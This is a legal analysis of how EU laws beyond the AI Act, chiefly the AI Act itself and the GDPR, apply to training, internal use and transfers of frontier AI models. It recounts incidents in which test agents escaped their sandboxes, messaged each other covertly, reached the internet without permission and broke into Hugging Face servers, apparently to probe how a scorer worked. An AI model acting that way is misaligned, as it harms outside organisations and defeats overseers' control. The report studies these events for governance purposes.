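# EU laws beyond the AI Act that could govern frontier AI training, internal use and weight transfers

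## Training runs, internal systems and weight transfers: the activity at issue

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties begin when a company places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Placing on the market means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time in the course of business. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the Union, including the company's own use.

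Developers train and test powerful AI models, use them internally, and store and move copies of them. Other EU laws, on data protection, exports, cybersecurity, product liability and foreign investment, each have their own conditions for when they apply, and some may cover these activities where the AI Act does not. Whether they do depends on how developers make and handle the models.

### From training run to release

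A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights hold the abilities the model acquired in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. For a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what current AI can do, the developer usually starts with small experiments, then uses many specialised chips for one large pre-training run on a very large body of text and other data. Further runs follow, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the computation strengthens behaviour that scored well. The developer also evaluates the model, which includes measuring dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems. Staff may use the model within the company. These stages overlap. Release comes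 last, through an app, a paid API or a download of the weights, though some models are never released.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of this as a single life cycle that begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to that life cycle and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers often derive one set of weights from another, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

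AI developers train and use some models that the public cannot access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) cites a statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. That figure covers both released and unreleased models, so it is weaker evidence of reliance on unreleased ones. OpenAI has supplied more direct evidence. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company began reinforcement learning runs in May and June 2026 for several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship product at the time. In July the company launched tens of thousands of agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) in one set of tests, on several models that included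 an internal one, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use carries risks of its own. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to read the company's private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders see very little of internal use, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to probe the model.

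Companies accept weaker safeguards for internal use because the users are employees they know, on computers the company controls. That is reasonable only as long as the control holds, and at OpenAI it failed during training, before anything had been released. In the runs that began in May, agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission. By 4 July, sustained agent activity had knocked that service out.

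Model weights can also be stolen before release, as soon as the developer saves the first copy. A thief who takes them early gets the model without the safeguards that the developer would have added for the public.

### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Act's category for models of this kind is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. It poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing capacity well ahead, under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the large pre-training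 run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks run from the time of the estimate.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four further duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the systemic risks.

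These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It acts through the AI Office, which can now demand information, request access to a model and require risk mitigation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also lists fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models is small for the job, with 36 people according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

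The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations during the summer, while lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applies to a model still being tested.

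### Regulations, directives and triggers

EU legislation consists mainly of regulations and directives. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation binds in full and applies directly in every Member State. The AI Act is a regulation, so courts in Paris and Stockholm apply the same text. A directive binds each Member State to a result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. Parliaments then have to pass national laws by a deadline, and a company's duties come from those laws.

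Two of the six laws at issue here are directives, which Member States must write into national law. The deadline for doing so was October 2024 for NIS2, on cybersecurity, and is 9 December 2026 for the revised Product Liability Directive. A developer with offices in one Member State and computers in another may therefore have to work out which of two national versions governs it. If a state is late, the duty may not exist there, because the Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. Regulations are more uniform, though national authorities still do much of the enforcement and issue most export licences.

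Every law of either form has a trigger, the legal condition an activity must meet for the law to apply. A trigger may not depend on facts that seem important. The law firm HSF Kramer pointed out in July 2026 that the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach depends on a failure of security and its consequences, and does not mention a human attacker. An intrusion by an AI agent can therefore meet the definition as easily as one by a criminal. The trigger also determines who has the duty, in this case the organisation that suffered the break-in.

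Whether a law applies to an activity does not show how dangerous the activity is. An export law with a list of controlled items covers a listed item even if it is fairly harmless, but the list does not restrict a dangerous item that stays where it is.

### Three test cases

This report compares the six laws by applying them to the same three hypothetical cases. In each case, the developer and its computers are in the EU.

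In the training case, a Paris developer trains an unreleased systemic-risk model in a Swedish data centre. The model has no customers yet, and nobody outside the company can use it.

In the internal-use case, the developer's staff and agents use that unreleased model. An agent under test breaks into another company's servers, which are also in the Union, without being told to.

In the transfer case, the weights leave the Union, and they can do so in three ways:

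- The developer copies them to its own server in a foreign country.
- The developer licenses them to a foreign firm, which receives a copy.
- Somebody steals them.

In a fourth variant, the weights stay in Sweden and a foreign customer gets only remote access. The customer sends requests over the internet, and the model runs in Sweden and returns its answers. The customer can use the model but cannot copy it or alter its weights directly, and the developer can cut off access at any time. A licence and remote access may be close commercial substitutes, but the difference between them could be decisive under a law triggered by moving an item across a border.

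### The Hugging Face incident

A real example of the internal-use case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without all the safeguards of its public products, in virtual machines that were supposed to be sealed off. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident.

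The agents got out, reached the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. According to OpenAI, the main actor was an internal-only research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

Over several days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that they obtained a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The credentials included access to the company's messaging platform. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

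Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about its own network on 19 July. Its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day, and the company went public on 21 July. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not recognise the significance of this. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

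OpenAI's first statement (2026) said the models were intent on getting test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, and they reached a different conclusion. About 1,200 agents had joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents already had a method for working out the flags, but their reasoning logs show that they assumed the automated scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. The attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check.

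METR's account is the better supported of the two. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI also reported in August that most of the agents already had the correct flag. However, the investigators spent six days on site, could examine only the dates OpenAI set, and did much of the reading with AI tools that they called often unreliable. Both accounts agree that no person directed the attack, and some of the agents' logs contain the observation that it fell outside their assigned task.

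OpenAI afterwards quarantined the internal model's weights and delayed some of its training runs. Both companies are American, but the internal-use case places the developer and the victim in the EU and otherwise stays close to these events.

### The six laws and their triggers

- **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):** someone processes personal data, which covers almost any operation on information about an identifiable living person.
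- **Dual-Use Regulation:** someone exports a listed item, meaning goods, software or technology named in its Annex I, or an unlisted item that falls under an end-use control because of who will use it or for what.
- **NIS2 Directive:** an organisation counts as a regulated entity, usually because of its sector and its size.
- **Cyber Resilience Act:** a company makes a product with digital elements, which can be hardware or software, available on the Union market.
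- **Revised Product Liability Directive:** a defective product causes a person damage of a kind that the directive recognises.
- **Investment screening regulation of 2026:** a foreign investor, directly or through a company that it controls in the Union, invests in a business there.

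## When a model counts as placed on the market or put into service

In the training and internal-use cases, the developer has not sold or published anything. Whether the AI Act applies therefore depends on what the Act means by "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and on its exclusions for research.

### Two notions from product law

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first "making available" of a system or model. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, for distribution or use on the Union market. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying an AI system for first use in line with its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer (a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority) or for the provider's "own use in the Union".

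Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a system or model, or has it developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. A company that trains a model but does neither is not that model's provider, and most of the Act's duties fall on providers.

"Placing on the market" and "putting into service" are terms from EU product law, which the Commission explains in its Blue Guide (2022), a handbook on the rules for goods such as toys and lifts. According to the Blue Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. Commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context. A charity can engage in it, depending on how regularly it supplies goods and what it intends. A product is put into service when the end user in the Union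 first uses it for its intended purpose.

Product law starts to apply when a product is placed on the market or put into service because it aims to let goods circulate across the single market under common safety rules. Before a product leaves the factory, there is no buyer to protect and no cross-border trade to obstruct, and other laws deal with workers' safety and pollution. Once it enters the market, authorities also have a finished object to inspect and one company to hold responsible. A rule limited to market entry would miss machines that manufacturers build for their own production lines, so EU machinery law also applies when a manufacturer puts a machine into service for its own use. The AI Act covers "own use" in the same way.

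This approach fits frontier AI poorly. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in AI legislation to the assumptions, inherited from product regulation, that development ends before deployment begins and that the risks arise from use outside the company. A model in training has no finished form, and staff may already rely on it.

### Different triggers for systems and models

The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface, software tools and permissions. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service. Under the same article, it applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model only when the provider places the model on the market, not when the provider puts it into service.

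The difference matters because the Article 55 duties for systemic-risk models all fall on the model's provider. Duties for systems depend mostly on their use, and the heaviest apply to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment. A coding assistant for the developer's own engineers would normally not be on that list. A developer that puts an internal system into service may therefore take on few duties, unless the model inside it also counts as placed on the market.

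Another obstacle is that Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, limits the exclusion to models whose *sole* purpose at that stage is research, development and prototyping. An unreleased model that helps researchers and also writes the company's billing software could therefore be excluded under the article's wording but not under the recital's. Recitals help courts interpret articles but cannot override them, as the Court of Justice has held many times.

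The same recital contains three further statements about a developer's own models:

- If a developer builds its model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
- The model duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.
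- General-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do.

The third statement arguably removes the relief for internal processes from the models at issue here. A developer could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that begin once a model is on the market. The statement would then have almost no effect, but the developer could add that a recital cannot create a trigger that the articles lack.

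### The research exclusions

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on an AI system or model, but only until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This second exclusion covers work done with a model and can last for the model's whole life.

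The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Excluded activities must still comply with other applicable Union law, so a training run outside the AI Act can still be subject to the GDPR or export controls.

An agent's escape from a test into real servers may not be enough to make the exercise a real-world test under the AI Act. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A developer that meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment was not running a trial of that kind. The argument for applying the Act is stronger when a test involves the live internet. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe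 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

The scientific exclusion matters most for a developer that uses an internal model to help build the next one. Under recital 25, AI systems outside the exclusion remain subject to the Act when a company uses them for research and development. The recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can run up to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be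 scientific research, and improving the process that trains commercial models would be product-oriented.

The analogy helps with the question of purpose but is weak on scale, because CERN's Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges. The GDPR's recital 159 also weighs against the analogy, since it counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A purpose test is hard to apply too, because a laboratory can publish a new training method as science and use it in a product within months. Still, the word "sole" makes it difficult for a company to claim the exclusion for a general model that its staff use for many kinds of work.

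### Four routes to covering internal use

Pistillo's memorandum for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the AI Act would apply to internal use. It leaves open whether the Act does apply.

The most direct reading relies on "own use". It has five premises:

1. A developer is a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name.
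2. Putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union.
3. Supply can be free, and in EU product law it amounts to making something available, so giving employees access is enough.
4. The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether insiders or outsiders use it.
5. If the company built the system for its staff, then use by staff is the intended purpose.

Together they imply that a developer puts an internal system into service by giving staff in the Union access to it. The objection is that this brings only the system into scope, while the important duties fall on the model's provider.

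Pistillo answers that a frontier model is of little use to staff until the developer connects it to tools and grants it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Once the developer puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market under recital 97. Any other result would be odd, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt those built on the most capable ones. Pistillo concedes that legislators might have accepted this, since the duties for models are in some ways a lighter version of the duties for systems. Kwon and Casper follow the same argument closely, so their agreement adds little independent support. The argument's weak point is that it relies on a recital to close a gap in Article 2, and the next sentence of that recital exempts purely internal processes.

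On a more ambitious reading, internal use is itself a placing on the market. Article 3(10) covers supply for "use" as well as for distribution, and it does not require payment. The EU's deforestation regulation uses the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" for goods that a company uses in its own business. If the phrase has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer that makes a system or model available to its own engineers supplies it for commercial use. This reading would cover models without relying on recital 97, but it has serious problems. It would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, as Pistillo admits. The definitions also refer to own use "in the Union" but to making available "on the Union market". Finally, the Blue Guide requires an offer or agreement between two persons, and a company does not normally contract with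 itself.

Article 2(1)(b) offers another route because it applies the Act to deployers in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority for any professional purpose. A developer's Paris office that uses an internal system is therefore a deployer, even if the company built the system abroad. However, in its guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the Commission interprets "use" as use after someone has placed a system on the market or put it into service, so this route may still depend on the own-use argument. Deployers also have far lighter duties than providers of systemic-risk models.

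The last route is Article 2(1)(c), which applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union if people use their system's output in the Union. Output includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions, and the Act makes no exception for the output of internal systems. On this reading, the Act applies to an internal research system that an American developer runs in the United States if its staff in Dublin use the results. However, recital 22 refers to output that is *intended* for use in the Union, so an incidental transfer may not be enough. The route also covers only systems, not models, and it is not relevant to the test cases, where the developer is already in the Union.

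Only the own-use reading, combined with recital 97, has a realistic chance of bringing an internal systemic-risk model within Article 55.

### When internal use counts under the Commission's guidelines

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models support part of that argument. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) sets out the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. In most of them, customers get access through an API, a cloud service, a download or a chatbot, or receive a copy on their own computers. One example covers a developer that uses the model in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for outsiders, or that affects natural persons' rights in the Union.

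Either condition is enough. The guidelines therefore treat internal use that fails recital 97's exemption as placing the model on the market. This goes further than the Act's articles, but the Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces the Act.

Lawyers give different practical advice based on the same passage. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, answers "Generally, no" on whether the Act applies to a model that a company only uses internally, subject to the two conditions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the answer depends on how the company uses the model.

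How much of AI developers' internal use the conditions cover depends largely on the meaning of "essential". It could describe an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, or generates the training data for the next public model, because the company may be unable to provide its service without it. It could also mean only that the service would stop if the model did, as when an unreleased model filters every customer's messages. The first reading would include most internal use at a frontier company, and the second very little. The condition about rights is easier to apply to ordinary business uses, such as screening job applicants, than to research.

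### What a company with released models owes during development

Pistillo distinguishes between whether the Act applies to an unreleased model at all and what a provider must do, before release, for a model that the Act does cover. Most frontier developers already sell models in the Union, so they are providers and have Article 55 duties for those models. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

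The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model lifecycle, including development before release. They should continue to develop, release or use a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable.

The reach of these duties depends on what counts as the same model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything derived from one large pre-training run as one model, so the duties still apply to an internal version of a released model with its safeguards removed. A new pre-training run starts a new model that has not been placed on the market. The company will need to show that it managed the risks during the new model's development only if it later releases the model or uses it in a way that counts as market placement.

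The notification rule in Article 52 fits awkwardly with the AI Act's exclusions for research and development. Its two-week period can begin before training does, but Article 3(63) excludes a model that its developer uses only for research and development before placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes the training activity. The provisions fit together most easily if early notification applies only to models that the developer intends to place on the market. A company that plans to keep its model in-house could then argue that it has nothing to notify, however large the training run.

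Even where the Act applies, the Commission learns much less about a model before release than after. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories to the Code owe a detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market. For a model in internal use, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. Signatories also define their own risk tiers, and could treat internal use as low-risk.

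### The dispute over the 2026 break-ins

The break-ins of summer 2026 made these questions an enforcement problem. The AI Office's requests of 24 August included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. One subject was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

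Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Some lawyers think it does not, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters argues that Article 2(8) excluded the activity because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models on the market, and Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. The gap would recur, because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Aviation avoids this gap by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights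 as well as on certified ones.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but they share the concern that future incidents may not be reportable.

The facts support their position better than Küsters's. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, although Küsters treats the incident as the work of an unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a company places a model on the market, so it cannot exclude later tests of a released model. Küsters's argument remains strong for the internal-only model, which played the larger part. It would fail only if that model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, or if OpenAI's internal use of it already counted as placing it on the market. If one new, unreleased model carried out a break-in, the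 AI Office would have only these contested arguments to rely on.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. This does not settle whether OpenAI had to, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that the law requires it. The paper adds that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of incidents.

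In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal probes could open that month.

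None of this commits the Commission to the view that the Act covers unreleased models. Both companies are providers of released models, which is enough for the AI Office to question them about security and monitoring. To base a formal decision on the internal-only model, the Commission would have to settle whether the Act covers it, and the company could challenge that decision before the Court of Justice.

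### The three test cases

In the training case, the Act probably does not apply to the run itself, because Article 2(8) excludes development work before release. It makes no difference that the Paris developer is using computers in Sweden. If the developer plans to release the model in the Union, it should notify the Commission early and manage systemic risks from the start, because it will have to account for them later. If it never plans to release the model, it has a good argument that it has no obligations under the Act. This changes if the run only adds training to a model the company already sells, because the two count as one model. The answer also becomes less certain once staff use intermediate versions for ordinary work while training continues.

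In the internal-use case, the answer depends on how the developer was using the model before the break-in. If its engineers already used the model every day through a coding assistant, the developer had arguably put a system into service and, through recital 97, placed the model on the market. The period Article 2(8) protects would then be over, and a later security test of the same model would not restart it. The developer would reply that its test software and its coding assistant are different systems, and that the test system was never in service. But the Article 55 duties apply to the model, and both systems use the same one.

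If nobody had used the model except in tests, the exclusion probably holds, even though the agent harmed an outside company. One might argue that the internal process affected the rights of natural persons, for instance if the agent reached personal data, but this treats an unplanned break-in as part of the developer's "internal process", which is a stretch. Harm to the victim's own rights does not defeat the exclusion, because a company is not a natural person.

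The transfer case is largely outside the AI Act. Neither notion applies to the movement of weights as such:

- **Copy to the developer's own foreign server:** the developer supplies nothing to anyone on the Union market.
- **Licence to a foreign firm:** the supply takes place outside the Union. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the developer generally becomes the model's provider if the licensee builds the model into a system and places that system on the Union market. It can avoid this by clearly excluding such use.
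- **Theft:** a thief's copying is not supply by the developer. The duty to protect the model against theft applies only if the model was already within the Act.
- **Remote access for a foreign customer:** the model runs in Sweden, but the customer uses it abroad, so the developer has probably not made it available on the Union market. Offering the same API to one customer in the Union would place the model on the market.

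## Processing personal data: the GDPR and training runs

A company that never releases its model may have no obligations under the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is triggered by the processing of personal data, whether or not a model is placed on the market. A developer therefore falls under it from the day it first collects text about people, often long before the large training run.

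### Processing and controllers

Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A name counts, and so does an unsigned forum post if somebody could reasonably trace its author. Article 4(2) defines processing as any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, use and erasure. A developer therefore processes personal data when it downloads a web page that names somebody, cleans the page for training, or uses it to adjust the model's weights.

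Most duties fall on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as the person or body that determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of the processing. In the training case this is the Paris developer, because it chose the data and decided what to do with them. If another company runs the Swedish data centre, that company is a processor, meaning it handles the data on the controller's behalf. Neither definition refers to customers, products or a market.

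The national data protection authorities read the law the same way. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), answered questions about AI from the Irish authority in December 2024. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model's development phase covers every stage before deployment, including collecting and preparing the training data and the training itself. National authorities should take the utmost account of the opinion, but only the courts can settle what the GDPR means.

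Every large pre-training run on web text will process personal data, because web text contains so much information about people. Later training runs may not. For example, a reinforcement learning run in which the model solves programming puzzles might use no personal data, unless the weights themselves contain it, which is disputed.

### Legitimate interest

Processing is lawful only on one of the six grounds in Article 6. Consent is unworkable for web text because the developer has no contact with the people who appear in it. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that a controller needs for a legitimate purpose unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The EDPB divides this ground into three conditions. The controller must meet all three and document its reasoning.

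The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Building a conversational assistant, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats can all qualify. An unreleased general-purpose model is harder to describe, because the developer may not know what it will be good for. The Board accepts that some of this is unknown early on, but expects the developer to explain the type of model, its expected functions and whatever else it already knows, such as whether the model is for internal deployment, sale or research. The Paris developer must therefore be able to say what its unreleased model is for, which the AI Act may not require.

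The controller next asks whether the processing is necessary, meaning whether it serves the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would do. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the same thing, the processing is unnecessary. A frontier developer can plausibly answer that no collection of text on the required scale is free of personal data. That answer justifies training on news articles that mention people, but not leaving lists of private phone numbers in the data, since filtering them out has little effect on the model's performance.

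The last condition is the balancing test, in which the controller weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Several of the Board's factors count against bulk scraping, which indiscriminately collects data about enormous numbers of people who have no relationship with the developer and may not know that their data are online. A sentence in the developer's privacy policy does not by itself mean that they could expect this use. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice similarly doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Facebook's processing.

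A developer that finds it fails the balancing test for legitimate interest can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires, such as replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, or waiting between collecting the data and training on them so that people can exercise their rights. The timing matters because Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest. After training, this right becomes largely theoretical, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model.

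### Sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as data that reveal a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. Any large sample of the web contains such data, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions.

The *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* judgment makes it harder for developers to avoid the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data. The Court held that when a controller collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains a single sensitive item and no exception applies. The exception that fits best is for data that the person has manifestly made public, which requires that they meant to do so, by a clear affirmative act. Somebody who writes openly about their own illness may satisfy this requirement,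 but a neighbour who writes about it does not satisfy it on their behalf.

A literal reading of the judgment would make almost any web-scale training set unlawful. This is the weakest point in the developer's case for training, since on the balancing test the developer at least has an argument. Authorities and courts have so far avoided the literal reading, most clearly in the Cologne ruling on Meta, discussed below.

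### Impact assessments and research

Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that will probably pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. Scraping a frontier training set almost certainly requires an assessment, because it is done on a large scale, involves a new technology and captures some sensitive data.

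If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to respond, can extend this by six, and can use its full powers if it thinks the controller has not sufficiently identified or mitigated the risk. On paper, this is a government check on a training run before it begins, which the AI Act does not provide. But the developer itself judges whether a high risk remains. If it concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it does not have to consult the authority or publish the assessment.

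The GDPR relaxes some rules for scientific research, but it has no general research exclusion like the one in Article 2(6) of the AI Act. For research, a controller may reuse data it collected for another purpose, keep them longer, and refuse to erase them if erasure would seriously impair the research. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the research allows it. Even if the Paris developer's training run counts as scientific research, the developer still needs a ground under Article 6 to process personal data. For sensitive data it also needs an exception under Article 9, and the research exception there applies only on the basis of a specific EU or national law.

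### Staff data and agents' logs

When a developer uses its model internally, the people in the data are mostly its employees. The model processes their prompts, code and messages, and the system records who made each request. The developer is the controller of this data. It can seldom rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. Article 88 allows Member States to add their own workplace rules, so French employment law matters too.

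Logs of what agents do raise a more awkward problem because they often contain personal data, which Article 5 allows a controller to keep only as long as its purpose requires. METR relied on such logs to reconstruct the Hugging Face incident, and a developer that deleted them after thirty days would have lost the evidence from late May by the time of the July outage. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so it does not require deletion after thirty days, and the EDPB lists better threat detection among the interests that can justify processing. A developer that wants to keep logs longer has to decide on the period in advance and give its reasons.

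An AI agent under test might break into another organisation's systems and copy its customer records to the developer's computers. The agent cannot be a controller, because the GDPR's definition covers only people and organisations. The developer would say that it never decided to collect the records, but it chose the goal, the tools and the computers, and the Court of Justice reads "controller" broadly. In 2018 the court held the administrator of a Facebook page jointly responsible with Facebook for visitors' data that the administrator could not see. It is therefore uncertain whether the developer is a controller when the agent copies the records. The developer's role is much clearer once its staff find them, because it then decides whether to keep, read or delete them. Investigating the incident would justify holding the records for a while, but training on them would be very hard to defend.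 The victim may also have a personal data breach to report.

### What the authorities can order

Article 58 gives each national authority the power to demand information and to enter a controller's premises and inspect its equipment. It can also:

- warn a controller that processing it intends to carry out is likely to break the law
- order it to bring its processing into compliance
- ban the processing, temporarily or permanently
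- order it to erase data
- suspend flows of data to a recipient outside the Union.

Authorities can use all of these powers even if the developer never releases the model. A ban on processing the training data would halt the run in Sweden, at least until the developer removed the personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about a Budapest district council, that an authority may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data on its own initiative. According to the EDPB, if erasing the unlawful part of a dataset is impossible, an authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the AI model itself, provided the order is proportionate.

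Fines for breaching the basic principles, including the need for a legal ground, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €400 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring an authority's order. Failing to carry out an impact assessment has a lower maximum of €10 million or 2%.

### Italy, Ireland and Cologne

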